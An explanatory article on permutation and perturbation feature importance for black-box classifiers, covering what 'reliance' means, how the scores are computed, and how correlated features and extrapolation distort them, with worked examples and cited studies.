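# Perturbation-Based Feature Importance for Black-Box Classifiers, and Why It Can Misstate What a Model Relies On

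## What it means for a classifier to rely on an input

Perturbation-based feature importance methods estimate what a trained machine-learning model depends on. An analyst changes part of the model's input, runs the model again, and records how much its outputs or errors change. This requires no access to the model's internals, so analysts can use it on a credit-scoring model or medical image classifier that is too complicated to read or belongs to someone else. Each input gets a number, usually called its "importance", but people use that word for several different things.

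### Classifiers, data and dependence

A classifier is a model that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. A bank's classifier might sort loan applicants into those likely to repay and those likely to default. Each input variable is called a feature. In the bank's table, a feature is a column such as salary or age, while in other kinds of data it might be a word or a patch of an image. The true class of a case is its label, or target. A learning algorithm builds the classifier by searching for a rule with a low loss on training data, which are past cases with known labels. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Because a classifier can fit quirks of its training data, developers measure its loss on held-out data, which are cases they kept out of training.

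A black-box classifier is one that analysts study only through its inputs and outputs. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick take their definition of black-box access from software testing, where the tester has complete control of the inputs and sees every output.

The marginal distribution of a feature describes how often each of its values occurs across all cases, whatever the other features are. Its conditional distribution describes how often each value occurs among cases with given values of the other features. Forty years in work is a common entry on a loan application, and so is an age of twenty, but no applicant has both. A row that combines them is an out-of-distribution input, a kind of input that the training data do not contain. The classifier still returns an answer for such a row, but the answer is an extrapolation, and training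 included no similar rows that could have corrected it.

Features are statistically dependent when knowing one changes the probabilities of the other. Correlation in the usual sense measures only how closely points follow a straight line. For a random point on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, the horizontal and vertical coordinates have zero correlation, because every point in the upper half has a mirror image below it and the two cancel. But the horizontal coordinate narrows the vertical one to at most two values. If the horizontal coordinate is 0.6, the vertical one must be 0.8 or −0.8. *An algorithm for quantifying dependence in multivariate data sets* (2012) uses this example to warn particle physicists that angular measurements can depend on other variables while showing almost no correlation with them. A table of correlations is therefore a poor guide to which features depend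 on each other.

### Why people ask

Auditors ask what a classifier relies on because basing a decision on certain protected attributes, such as race or sex, can be unlawful or unacceptable. Deleting a protected attribute's column is not enough, because ZIP codes, surnames and occupations can carry the same information, as *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) points out. Sometimes auditors cannot even query the model. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) studied COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, by fitting their own models to its published scores. They concluded that race, sex and their potential proxies were probably not the dominant factors in COMPAS. This conclusion holds only if at least one of their accurate substitute models relies on those attributes as much as COMPAS does.

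Developers worry instead about shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the intended task. A good test score does not rule them out. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that most of the X-ray classifiers' performance came from shortcuts, and warned that the same shortcuts can appear in data from other hospitals, so a classifier that relies on them can pass an external test too. Perturbation checks for shortcuts more directly. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) edited chest X-rays to add one disease while leaving the rest of the anatomy unchanged, and their readers judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. Adding a lung mass to clear scans raised one current model's predictions for the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points. Some of the change in such tests may be correct,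 because the editor often added an unrequested enlarged heart, but that can hardly explain all of it.

Scientists often train a classifier on, say, patient records and find out which features it relies on in order to learn about the disease rather than the model. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that knowing what the model relies on is not enough to draw conclusions about the disease. Accurate predictions show that the model matches the outcomes, and a faithful explanation shows how the model arrives at its predictions, but neither shows that the disease works in the same way. On their account, the explanation can at most suggest a hypothesis, and only with support from outside the model.

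### Changing an input and watching the result

Datta and colleagues give the example of a moving company that screens job applicants by algorithm. Gender and the ability to lift heavy weights are both inputs, and both correlate with being hired. The classifier approves 20% of women. When the analyst replaces every woman's gender entry with a random value, the number of approvals stays the same. Doing the same to lifting ability raises the hiring of women by 20%. So the classifier uses lifting ability and makes no detectable use of gender. The analyst could not have learned this from the correlation between gender and hiring.

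Whether this clears the company depends on what the auditor wanted to rule out. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) shows that common fairness criteria differ mainly in the sense in which a protected attribute must be irrelevant. Demographic parity requires decisions to be statistically independent of gender. The moving company's classifier fails that requirement even if it never uses the gender column, because women lift less on average.

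An analyst who perturbs an input can measure the change in the classifier's outputs or in its loss. Only the loss requires labels, and it can stay flat even when the outputs change a great deal, if the perturbation corrects as many predictions as it spoils. The analyst also has to choose what to replace the old value with, and different choices can give different scores. The perturbation changes only the input, so raising the salary entered on a loan application shows how the classifier responds to that entry, but not how an actual pay rise would affect repayment.

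An explanation can cover the model as a whole or a single prediction. A global score summarises a feature's role over many cases, while an attribution explains one prediction by giving each feature a score. Suppose 1% of applicants have a past bankruptcy and the classifier refuses all of them for it. Averaged over everyone, the bankruptcy field will look minor, though it decides the outcome for those applicants. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects to using global importance in decisions about individuals because it is a statistic about averages. Datta and colleagues connect the two levels. For each applicant, they compute the probability that randomly replacing the feature's value flips the classification. The mean of that probability over all applicants is a global score.

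### Three meanings of reliance

In the plainest sense, a classifier relies on a feature if it depends functionally on it, meaning that changing that feature alone changes the output for at least one input. Raskutti and colleagues write this as the largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all pairs of inputs x and x′ that differ only in the feature, where f is the model. If this value is zero, the model does not use the feature. The definition does not refer to any dataset, so the pairs include inputs that nobody will ever submit.

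Performance reliance is how much a fixed model's loss rises when the analyst uses a stated replacement rule to make a feature uninformative. Fisher and colleagues take the feature's value from one random case and everything else, including the label, from another. They divide the loss on these mixed cases by the loss on the original cases. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that replacing the feature doubles the loss. The ratio can fall below 1, for instance when the model has the direction of a relationship backwards and predicts better without the feature's information. Fisher and colleagues prefer the word "reliance" because "importance" also covers attempts to learn about the data. Other measures use the difference between the two losses instead of their ratio. One is permutation importance, the best-known score of this kind, which shuffles one column of the data.

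Feature-target association is a property of the data and can be defined without a model. A feature has this association if it carries information about the label, either alone or beyond what other features carry. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) give the example of a doctor who has measured several biomarkers and may ask which ones are associated with the disease, or whether one is still worth measuring once the others are known. A feature can meet either condition without meeting the other. A noisy copy of a useful biomarker predicts the disease on its own but adds nothing once the original is known. If the label is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, each coin alone carries no information about the label, but the two together determine it.

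### One salary in two currencies

Suppose the bank's table lists each applicant's salary in both dollars and euros, converted at a fixed exchange rate. The classifier uses only the dollar column and approves anyone who earns at least $40,000. Half of the applicants earn that much. Of those, 90% repay, compared with 10% of the rest, so the classifier is wrong in 10% of cases.

The classifier functionally depends on the dollar entry, because changing it can flip the decision, but not on the euro entry, which never affects the decision. Performance reliance is the increase in error when each applicant's entry is replaced with that of a random other applicant. Replacing the dollar salaries this way makes the decisions unrelated to repayment and raises the error rate from 10% to 50%, a ratio of 5 or a difference of 40 percentage points. Replacing the euro salaries leaves it at 10%. But the two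 columns have the same association with repayment, because they contain the same information. Either one predicts repayment well alone and adds nothing once the other is known.

| | Dollar column | Euro column |
|---|---|---|
| Functional dependence | yes | no |
| Error rate after scrambling (10% before) | 50% | 10% |
| Association with repayment, alone | strong | equally strong |
| Association beyond the other column | none | none |

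An analyst would be wrong to conclude from the performance scores that euro salaries are unrelated to repayment, or to conclude from the association between the two that the classifier must be using the euro salaries.

The bank could also have ended up with a classifier that reads only the euros or, as in an example from Raskutti and colleagues, one that averages two identical features and so depends functionally on both. All of these classifiers make the same decision about every real applicant. To tell them apart, the analyst has to submit a row in which the two salaries don't match, say $60,000 next to the euro equivalent of $10,000, and no such applicant exists. Finding out which features a model uses can therefore require testing it on rows for which nobody needs a prediction.

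The same separation appears in real systems. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) showed four language models pairs of simulated patients and asked which patient should have priority. Some fields varied with a hidden group but carried no information about risk. A careful learner could have worked this out from the eighty labelled examples in the prompt, and a Bayesian regression on the same examples gave the fields an average effect of zero. But switching those fields to the values the patient would have had in the other group changed the language models' probability of choosing that patient by 21 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. When Wu and Xiao made the fields predictive enough for the regression's effect to reach 23 points, the effect for DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 24 to 21. The change in that model's decisions therefore could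 not, on its own, distinguish unwarranted use of the fields from roughly warranted use.

It is harder to notice when an input is associated with the label but the classifier doesn't use it, because information in the data is easily mistaken for information in the model. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that a data set can contain spurious correlations that the predictor doesn't use. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on chest X-rays with a whole rectangle around the lungs blacked out, and these still detected fluid around the lungs far better than chance. The rest of the image therefore carries information about the label, but this result doesn't show that a classifier trained on complete images uses that information. To test this, they took classifiers trained on complete images and ran them on masked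 ones. For all five diseases, the classifiers did better without the lungs than with only the lungs. This is evidence about what the classifiers use, though it is weaker than it looks, since a blacked-out X-ray is unlike anything in their training data.

### A threshold that no applicant reaches

Functional dependence can also exist without any practical effect. Suppose the bank's classifier refuses anyone who lists more than 200 dependants, and the largest number in any real application is 11. Changing the entry from 2 to 300 turns an approval into a refusal, so the classifier depends on the feature, but deleting the rule would change no real prediction. Shuffling the column only moves real values between applicants, so it never produces a number above 200, and the performance reliance is zero. *Relative Feature Importance* (2020) states that the model's behaviour outside the domain of evaluation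 is irrelevant to scores of this type, and that the replacement rule determines that domain. Zero is a sensible score for forecasting defaults, but the wrong one for a security tester concerned with what a stranger might type into the form.

A replacement rule can also give a feature a high score because of inputs that never occur in real data. Suppose the classifier in the two-salary example also refuses any applicant whose dollar and euro entries don't match. No real row triggers this rule, so decisions about real applicants stay the same. Scrambling the euro column triggers it for almost every row, so the classifier refuses nearly everyone and the error rate rises to about 50%. The euro column now scores as high as the dollar column. Ewald and colleagues prove that a feature can be scored as important even when it has no association with the target. In their example, two features are always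 equal and the target is unrelated noise. The model outputs the difference between the features, which is always zero. Replacing one feature with independent draws triples the mean squared error, from 1 to 3.

Ordinary users see these disagreements as conflicting rankings. Ewald and colleagues describe a data scientist who trains a model on 731 days of bicycle rentals and computes two standard scores, one by shuffling each column and one by retraining without it. Temperature, season and humidity rank near the top under both scores but in different orders, so she cannot tell which feature matters most. Researchers disagree about which sense of reliance should be called importance. Whichever they choose, she needs to know whether a given score measures functional dependence, performance reliance or feature-target association, and when it fails to measure what it is meant to.

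## How permutation importance is computed

Permutation importance is the score the data scientist got by shuffling each column. It takes little compute because she doesn't have to train another model. She needs only the fitted classifier, a table of labelled rows and a measure of how good the predictions are.

### Shuffle, score, subtract

scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a documentation page for a Python machine-learning library, sets out the steps. The analyst first scores the classifier on the intact table and calls the result s. If she measures accuracy, s is the share of rows that the classifier gets right. Then she shuffles the values in column j, leaving the labels and all other columns in place, and scores the classifier again on the altered table. She does this K times with a fresh shuffle each time, which gives the scores s₁ to s_K. The importance of feature j is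 the average drop:

importance of j = s − (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

She then restores the column and moves on to the next one. If she measures a loss, where lower is better, she subtracts the original loss from the loss after shuffling, so that a positive number still means worse predictions. In the R package *xplainfi*, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) define the score this way, as a difference between two expected losses.

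Shuffling a column reassigns its values to random rows without changing its marginal distribution. This breaks the feature's link with the label, as intended, but also its links with the other features, which can distort the scores when features are correlated.

For example, suppose a table has two columns of zeros and ones. X1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and X2 equals X1 in 90% of rows. The label is X1, and the classifier outputs X1, so its accuracy is 1.0. Shuffling X1 gives each row a value from a random row, which matches the label half the time. Accuracy falls to 0.5, so X1 scores 0.50. Shuffling X2 changes no predictions, so X2 scores 0, even though X2 alone predicts the label with 90% accuracy. If the classifier output X2 instead, shuffling X2 would lower its accuracy from 0.9 to 0.5, and the scores would be 0 for X1 and 0.40 for X2.

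### From random forests to any model

Permutation importance comes from Breiman's *Random Forests* (2001). A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on the class. Each tree learns from a random sample of the rows, drawn with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of them. These rows are "out-of-bag" for that tree and can serve as its held-out data.

After growing each tree, Breiman shuffled each feature in turn among the tree's out-of-bag rows, which had not been used to train it, and recorded the tree's votes. Once the forest was complete, he took the class with the most votes for each row, separately for each shuffled feature, and compared it with the true label. A feature's score was the percentage increase in the error rate over the rate with unshuffled data. A single run of 1,000 trees scored every feature without a separate test set.

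In one example, Breiman used the votes of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 issues to predict their party. Shuffling the votes on the fourth issue tripled the error. As a check, he trained a random forest on that issue alone, and it misclassified 4.3% of members, about the same as a forest that used all 16.

Random-forest software has since moved away from this version. According to SAS's manual *The HPFOREST Procedure*, Breiman and Cutler decided in 2003 that the error rate was too volatile when there were many features, and recommended using the margin instead. The margin is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability among the other classes. Programs now also tend to score each tree and average the results, whereas Breiman scored the combined vote. The two methods can disagree because shuffling a feature can change many trees' votes without changing the majority.

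Fisher and colleagues turned the idea into a measure for any model. To estimate the ratio described earlier, which they call "model reliance", they average the loss over every possible mix of one row's feature value with the rest of a different row:

model reliance = loss on the mixed rows / loss on the original rows

Breiman's percentages carry the same information. His tripled error is a ratio of 3, where 1 would mean no reliance.

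The ratio falls below 1 when a model uses a feature the wrong way round. Suppose a classifier outputs the binary feature X1, but the label equals X1 in only 20% of rows, so the classifier is wrong 80% of the time. Scrambling X1 turns its answers into coin flips, which are wrong 50% of the time, so the ratio is 50/80, or about 0.63. Fisher and colleagues point out that in many cases where such a model exists, another model predicts better and has a ratio of exactly 1. In this example, a model that always predicts the label 1 does both.

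The ratio is undefined in the original two-feature example because the classifier makes no errors, so its ordinary loss is zero. To avoid dividing by zero, Fisher and colleagues assume that the ordinary loss is above zero, and note that most of their results also hold for the difference. Within one model, the ratio and the difference always rank the features in the same order, since the ordinary loss is the same for every feature. They can disagree when comparing models. A rise in error from 1% to 3% gives a larger ratio than a rise from 20% to 40% (3 versus 2), but a much smaller difference (2 versus 20 percentage points).

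Using every pair of rows takes almost 100 million predictions per feature for a table of 10,000 rows. *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* (2018) notes that the computation grows with the square of the number of rows. A shuffle needs only one prediction per row, but it leaves one row, on average, with its own value. This makes the score slightly too low in a very small table but hardly matters in a large one. Fisher and colleagues also offer a version that avoids this flaw and needs little computation, in which the analyst splits the table in half and swaps the feature's values between the halves.

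### Accuracy, log loss or AUC

A classifier usually computes a probability for each class and then picks the most probable one. Accuracy depends only on which class it picks. Log loss is the average over rows of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, uses the order of the probabilities. With two classes, it is the chance that the classifier gives a random positive row a higher probability of being positive than a random negative row, with ties counting as half.

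Suppose half of a bank's applicants have a steady job and, independently, half have savings. The classifier correctly estimates a 90% chance of repayment for applicants with both, 70% for those with only the job, 30% for those with only savings and 10% for those with neither. The bank approves anyone above 50%, so approval depends entirely on having a steady job. The table shows what happens when an analyst shuffles the savings column.

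| Measure | Before | After shuffling savings | Importance of savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Log loss | 0.468 | 0.535 | 0.067 |
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

Savings move every applicant's probability by 20 percentage points but never change a decision, so their importance is zero when measured by accuracy. That zero is correct if the bank only approves or refuses applications, but misleading if it also uses the probabilities to set interest rates. Log loss can overstate a feature's importance, because a single confident mistake can dominate it. If the classifier in the two-feature example outputs probabilities of 0 and 1, shuffling X1 raises its log loss from zero to infinity.

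The choice of performance measure matters most when one class is rare. If 5% of borrowers default, a classifier that approves everyone is right 95% of the time, and every feature has zero importance when measured by accuracy. Janitza, Strobl and Boulesteix (2013), in *An AUC-based permutation variable importance measure for random forests*, explain why less extreme cases have the same problem. A forest trained on such data predicts the rare class only for rows with a very specific pattern of values. Shuffling a feature seldom creates that pattern, so rows from the common class keep their correct predictions. Most rows from the rare class were misclassified before the shuffle and stay misclassified. The rows that lose a correct prediction are too few to change the overall error rate much.

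Janitza and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 65 features, of which 15 were related to the label. With 500 rows and 1% in the rare class, scores based on the error rate did no better than chance at ranking related features above unrelated ones. Scores based on AUC, which gives both classes the same weight, could still distinguish the two groups of features. With 1,000 rows and 10% in the rare class, both versions worked well. Janitza and colleagues recommend AUC for finding relevant features in unbalanced data, but accept the error rate when the analyst wants to know about the error rate itself.

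AUC is not always enough to judge feature importance on unbalanced problems. *FORTE* (Arun, Ren et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest finds features that its recommender systems can do without. For one model that predicts which items users will click through to, shuffling 189 groups of features together improved AUC by about 2%, which suggests that the model was better off without them. But the same shuffling worsened PR-AUC, which puts more weight on whether the highest-ranked items get clicks, by about 3.8%.

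### Training rows or held-out rows

The analyst also has to choose which rows to shuffle. scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)* adds two columns of random values to a table of Titanic passengers and trains a random forest to predict who survived. The random columns ranked much higher on the training rows than on held-out rows, because the forest had fitted accidental patterns in them that helped its predictions only on the training rows.

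The high training scores are correct in one sense, because the forest does use the random columns. On held-out rows, shuffling these columns can still change predictions, but it fixes about as many errors as it introduces. So a score near zero on held-out rows means that the column doesn't help the classifier with new cases, though the classifier may still use it.

Most analysts want to know about new cases, so they should use held-out rows. Khan, Saarela and Kustra (2022), in *A Generalized Variable Importance Metric and Estimator for Black Box Machine Learning*, use them because errors on training data understate the true error. Fisher and colleagues prove that training rows can also work if the class of possible models is simple enough and there are enough rows. The reliance measured on a sample is then close to the true value for every model in the class at once, including the one trained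 on that sample. A large neural network fitted to a few thousand rows is far from meeting these conditions.

### How many shuffles

The score varies from shuffle to shuffle. In the two-feature example with ten rows, five of each value, the accuracy after shuffling X1 averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.17. A single shuffle usually gives X1 a score of 0.4 or 0.6, but about one time in five it gives 0.2 or 0.8. With 10,000 rows the standard deviation is 0.005, so one shuffle is enough for most purposes.

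Arun and colleagues show that a single shuffle is already an unbiased estimate of the average over all possible shuffles, and that using R shuffles divides its variance by R. For AUC, they also prove that the variance falls at least in proportion to the number of rows, provided that the model scores each row separately. They then compare adding shuffles with adding rows for the same computing time, using a single shuffle of 1.5 million rows as the reference. One shuffle of 150,000 rows matched the reference ranking of features better than ten shuffles of 15,000 rows did, with a rank correlation 0.11 to 0.28 higher. They still advise three to five shuffles when rows are scarce. Their evidence concerns the ranking of features, so an analyst who needs an accurate value for one feature may want more shuffles.

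Small data sets call for many more shuffles. *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing* (2026) used the ratio form on a regression model with only 86 observations. It split the data into five parts, trained the model on four and shuffled each feature 200 times in the fifth. Repeating this with each part in turn gave 1,000 ratios per feature. For all but one feature, the middle 95% of the ratios included values of 1 or below, so it remained possible that the model did just as well with the feature shuffled.

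The spread of importance scores across shuffles is too narrow to serve as a confidence interval because it reflects only the randomness of shuffling, not the chance variation in which rows are in the dataset.

### What the score equals in a linear model

For most classifiers, nobody can say in advance what score a feature should get, but the score can be worked out by hand for a linear model that predicts a number, with squared error as the loss. The model's prediction is a constant plus a sum of terms βⱼxⱼ, one for each feature, where the coefficient βⱼ is how much the prediction rises when xⱼ rises by 1.

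Let r be the model's error on some row, meaning the true value minus the prediction. If a shuffle replaces xⱼ with x′ⱼ, the new error is r + βⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ). Its square is

r² + 2rβⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) + βⱼ²(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²

The first term is the ordinary loss, which the analyst subtracts. The second averages to zero if the model was fitted to these rows by least squares, because least squares leaves errors that average zero and have no correlation with any of the features. In the third term, the average squared gap between two random values from the same column is twice the column's variance. So the expected score per row is

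2βⱼ² × variance of xⱼ

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove this result for the sum over rows instead of the average. They use it to check permutation scores on simulated data where they know the right answer. Each feature is uniform between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12. A feature with a coefficient of 1 should score 2 × 1/12, or about 0.167, and a feature with a coefficient of 1.5 should score 2 × 2.25/12, or 0.375. The second score is more than twice the first because the formula squares the coefficient.

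The factor of 2 comes from the randomness of the replacement. If the analyst replaced every value with the column's average, the loss would rise by only βⱼ² times the variance. Shuffled values have the same variance as the originals, which doubles the rise. A feature with a large coefficient can still score low if it has nearly the same value in every row, because shuffling it then changes little. The choice of units does not affect the score. Recording salary in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies βⱼ² by a million and divides the variance by a million.

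Khan and colleagues show that in more complicated models, the rise in squared error from permuting a feature equals the average squared change in the prediction, provided that the model predicts the true average outcome for every combination of features and the remaining noise is independent of them. If the features' effects also simply add up, this rise is twice the variance of the feature's own effect, even when that effect is nonlinear.

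Fisher and colleagues cover linear models whose coefficients did not come from least squares. With two features, permuting x₁ raises the expected loss by 2β₁ times the covariance between x₁ and y − β₂x₂, the outcome minus the other feature's term. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. If β₁ and this covariance have opposite signs, permuting x₁ lowers the expected loss and the ratio falls below 1, as it did for the classifier that used X1 in the wrong direction.

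### Interactions and poor models

Permutation scores also include a feature's interactions with other features. In the earlier example of two fair coins, the label is 1 when exactly one lands heads, a rule known as exclusive-or. Testing one feature at a time would discard both coins. A classifier that computes the rule is always right, but shuffling either coin lowers its accuracy to 0.5, so each coin scores 0.50. According to *Conditional Variable Importance for Random Forests*, permutation importance has a key advantage here over screening features one by one, and geneticists have used it to find markers that matter only in combination with others.

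The drawback is that the scores don't sum to the classifier's total improvement over guessing. The two coins' scores sum to 1.0, but the classifier's accuracy is only 0.5 higher than guessing, and shuffling both coins at once also lowers accuracy by only 0.5. The entire improvement comes from the interaction between the coins, and each coin's score includes all of it. An analyst who turned the scores into percentages of the classifier's accuracy would count that improvement twice.

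The coins also show why a low score in a poor model is weak evidence about the feature. Logistic regression is a standard classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. No weighted sum fits exclusive-or better than a constant does, so with enough data, both weights come out at about zero and the classifier gives every row a probability of 50%. Both coins then score zero, although together they determine the label. The scores are correct for this classifier, which does not use the coins, but a better classifier would depend on them entirely.

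scikit-learn therefore advises analysts to check a model's performance on held-out data before computing any importances. It doesn't set the bar very high. The model in its own example explains only about 36% of the variation in how patients' diabetes progressed, which is well above chance but leaves plenty of room for a better model to rank the same features differently.

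## Why correlated features distort permutation scores

Shuffling a column breaks its links with the label and with every other column. If the columns are independent, the score reflects only the lost information about the label, but if they are correlated, the score can come out too high or too low. It can be too high because the shuffled table may contain combinations of values that were absent from the training data, and bad predictions for those rows raise the score. It can be too low because several similar columns may carry the same information, so shuffling any one of them barely hurts the model's predictions and all of them look unimportant.

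### Rows that never occur

In the two-feature example, X2 equals X1 in 90% of rows, so the two differ in 10%. Shuffling X1 makes them independent, and they then differ in 50% of rows. Mistakes on mismatched rows therefore count five times as much in the shuffled table as in the real one. The example's classifier ignores X2 and handles mismatched rows as well as any others, so this doesn't affect its scores. The extra weight could distort the scores of a classifier that had learned something odd about mismatched rows.

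Shuffling a column in a real table can produce impossible rows. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), a later version of the paper by Hooker and Mentch, criticizes permutation scores because such rows force the model to extrapolate. Hooker and colleagues point out that if a model includes both gender and pregnancy status, shuffling the pregnancy column makes it assess pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Other shuffled rows are unusual but possible. In *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features*, Altmann shuffles the weekday column of the bicycle-rental data and gets a Wednesday marked as a non-working day, which happens on public holidays.

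With numerical features, shuffling produces combinations that range from common to very rare in the original data. Suppose two features are each spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of about 0.9. In a table of 2,000 rows, no more than about five would have values more than 0.5 apart. After shuffling one feature, about 500 would. A quarter of the rows used to compute the score would then lie in a region where the model had almost no training data.

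### Three classifiers that agree on every real row

Now suppose X2 is an exact copy of X1, so mismatched rows never occur in the data, and the label still equals X1. One classifier outputs X1 and another outputs X2. A third outputs "X1 and X2", which is 1 only when both features are 1. All three classify every real row correctly, but their permutation scores differ.

| Classifier's output | Accuracy on real rows | Score of X1 | Score of X2 |
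|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| X2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| X1 and X2 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The 0.25 comes from shuffling X1, which leaves only X2 matching the label. When X2 is 0, the third classifier correctly outputs 0 whatever X1 is. When X2 is 1, its output follows the shuffled X1 and is wrong half the time, so it is wrong in a quarter of all rows.

The two scores add up to 0.50 for each classifier, as they would for any classifier that is perfect on the real rows. Shuffling can produce a mismatched row in which X1 is 1 and X2 is 0. If X1 was shuffled, the label matches X2, so a classifier that outputs 1 for this row is wrong. If X2 was shuffled, the label matches X1, so a classifier that outputs 0 is wrong. Either output therefore adds to exactly one of the two scores, and the same is true for the row in which X1 is 0 and X2 is 1. The classifier's outputs for these two impossible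 inputs determine how the 0.50 is split between the features.

The training data contain no information about those answers. Even if mismatched rows occasionally occur, the training set may not include any. If X2 differs from X1 in 1% of cases, a training set of 100 rows has a 37% chance of containing no mismatch. The algorithm's choice between X1 and X2 may then depend on which column comes first in the table.

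It is disputed whether the differing scores are an error. The three classifiers are different functions, and the scores describe how each responds to its inputs. An auditor who wants to know which column a classifier uses would want 0.50 for the first classifier and 0 for the second, but a scientist who wants to know how X1 relates to the label gets a different score from each classifier, even though all three are equally accurate.

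Hooker and colleagues write that applying permutation to a known, fixed function treats each feature as something that can change on its own, and that whether this is appropriate depends on the application. Their main complaint concerns models that stand in for an unknown relationship. They compare such a model's scores with the scores the true relationship would get, and call the difference a bias.

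### Ten features with known coefficients

To measure that bias, Hooker and colleagues generated data from an equation that they chose themselves:

outcome = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5·x₇ + 0.8·x₈ + 1.2·x₉ + 1.5·x₁₀ + noise

The outcome is a number rather than a class, so that the coefficients give the correct order of importance. All ten features are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The features are independent except for x₁ and x₂, whose correlation the experimenters can set. In each of 50 runs, they drew 2,000 rows and fitted a random forest, a linear model and a neural network with 20 hidden units. They then averaged each feature's rank across the runs.

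When all features were independent, the linear models, forests and neural networks all ranked them correctly, including the tie among the first five. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked that pair above x₃, x₄ and x₅, although all five have the same coefficient. They often ranked the pair above x₉ too, whose coefficient is larger. The linear models still ranked the features correctly.

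A second experiment varied the correlation and the number of rows, with the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ reduced to 0.8 so that both should rank below x₃, x₄ and x₅. With few rows, even a weak correlation made the pair rank too high. Adding rows fixed this when the correlation was weak. It also helped when the correlation was strong, but even 5,000 rows were not enough, because extra data from the same distribution still leave the corners nearly empty.

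Hooker and colleagues stress that neither correlated features nor a flexible model is enough on its own to cause a large bias. A linear model uses the same coefficient for a feature everywhere, including regions without training data, and it extrapolates correctly in the simulation because the true relationship is also linear. A forest or network isn't constrained in this way, but with independent features it doesn't have to extrapolate, because the shuffled rows fall among the training rows. The problem arises when a flexible model is trained on correlated features, which is very common in practice. *TRIP* (2025) reports a similar pattern from its simulations, in which correlated features scored far higher under plain shuffling than when their new values had to fit the rest of the row, while independent features scored about the same both ways.

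These experiments measure bias against a known equation, so they don't show that the scores misdescribe the fitted forests. The forests may respond to x₁ and x₂ more strongly in the empty corners than the equation does.

### What forests do in the empty corners

A decision tree cuts the input space into rectangles, called leaves, and predicts the average outcome of the training rows in each leaf. Suppose the outcome equals x₁, and x₂ has no effect on it but nearly always has almost the same value as x₁. A tree with a single split can cut at x₁ = 0.5 or at x₂ = 0.5, and the two cuts divide the training rows almost identically. Either tree predicts about 0.25 for the lower half of the data and 0.75 for the upper half.

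Suppose both features are 0.1 in some row, and a shuffle raises x₂ to 0.9. The tree that splits on x₁ still predicts 0.25, but the tree that splits on x₂ now predicts 0.75, an average over training rows where both features are high. The prediction of a forest with equal numbers of both trees rises from 0.25 to 0.5, although the true outcome is still 0.1. So x₂ gets a positive importance score even though it has no effect on the outcome.

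Real trees are deeper and have much smaller leaves where the data are dense. But a leaf that covers an empty corner must extend far enough to include some training rows, which can lie at either end of the data. Hooker and colleagues plotted the average prediction of 100 forests, each trained on 200 rows of this kind of data. The predictions followed x₁ alone among the training rows, as they should, but depended on both features elsewhere.

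This explains why a useless feature scores above zero, but not why the scores of x₁ and x₂ both rise when they have equal effects. Hooker and colleagues attribute that to the strength of the pair's combined signal. Because x₁ and x₂ rise and fall together, their sum accounts for nearly four times as much variation in the outcome as x₃ does, compared with twice as much if they were independent. The trees therefore use more of their splits on the pair.

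Scoring each tree separately, as random-forest software now tends to do, may exaggerate the effect further. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are exact copies and the outcome is their sum. Half the trees predict 2x₁ and half predict 2x₂, both of which are correct. Permutation scores grow with the square of the coefficient, so x₁ scores 4 units in half the trees and 0 in the rest, an average of 2. The whole forest predicts x₁ + x₂, and shuffling x₁ in that prediction gives a score of 1. In the simulations, the out-of-bag scores, which average over single trees, ranked the pair too high most clearly in small data sets.

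Neural networks have a different weakness. A network fits a smooth surface to the training rows, but the data doesn't constrain that surface where there are no rows. When Hooker and colleagues trained 100 networks on data in which only x₁ mattered, predictions differed much more between networks away from the data than among it. They compare this to high-degree polynomials, which swing wildly outside the range of the points they fit. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel out in the score. If one network's prediction for a shuffled row is 0.3 too high and another's is 0.3 too low, each has a squared error of 0.09.

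### Earlier work on forests

*Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007), an early study of why random forests favour some features over others, examined features with different numbers of categories. In its simulations, useless features had permutation scores close to zero on average, but the scores varied most for features with many categories, so a useless feature with many categories could easily look important in a single analysis.

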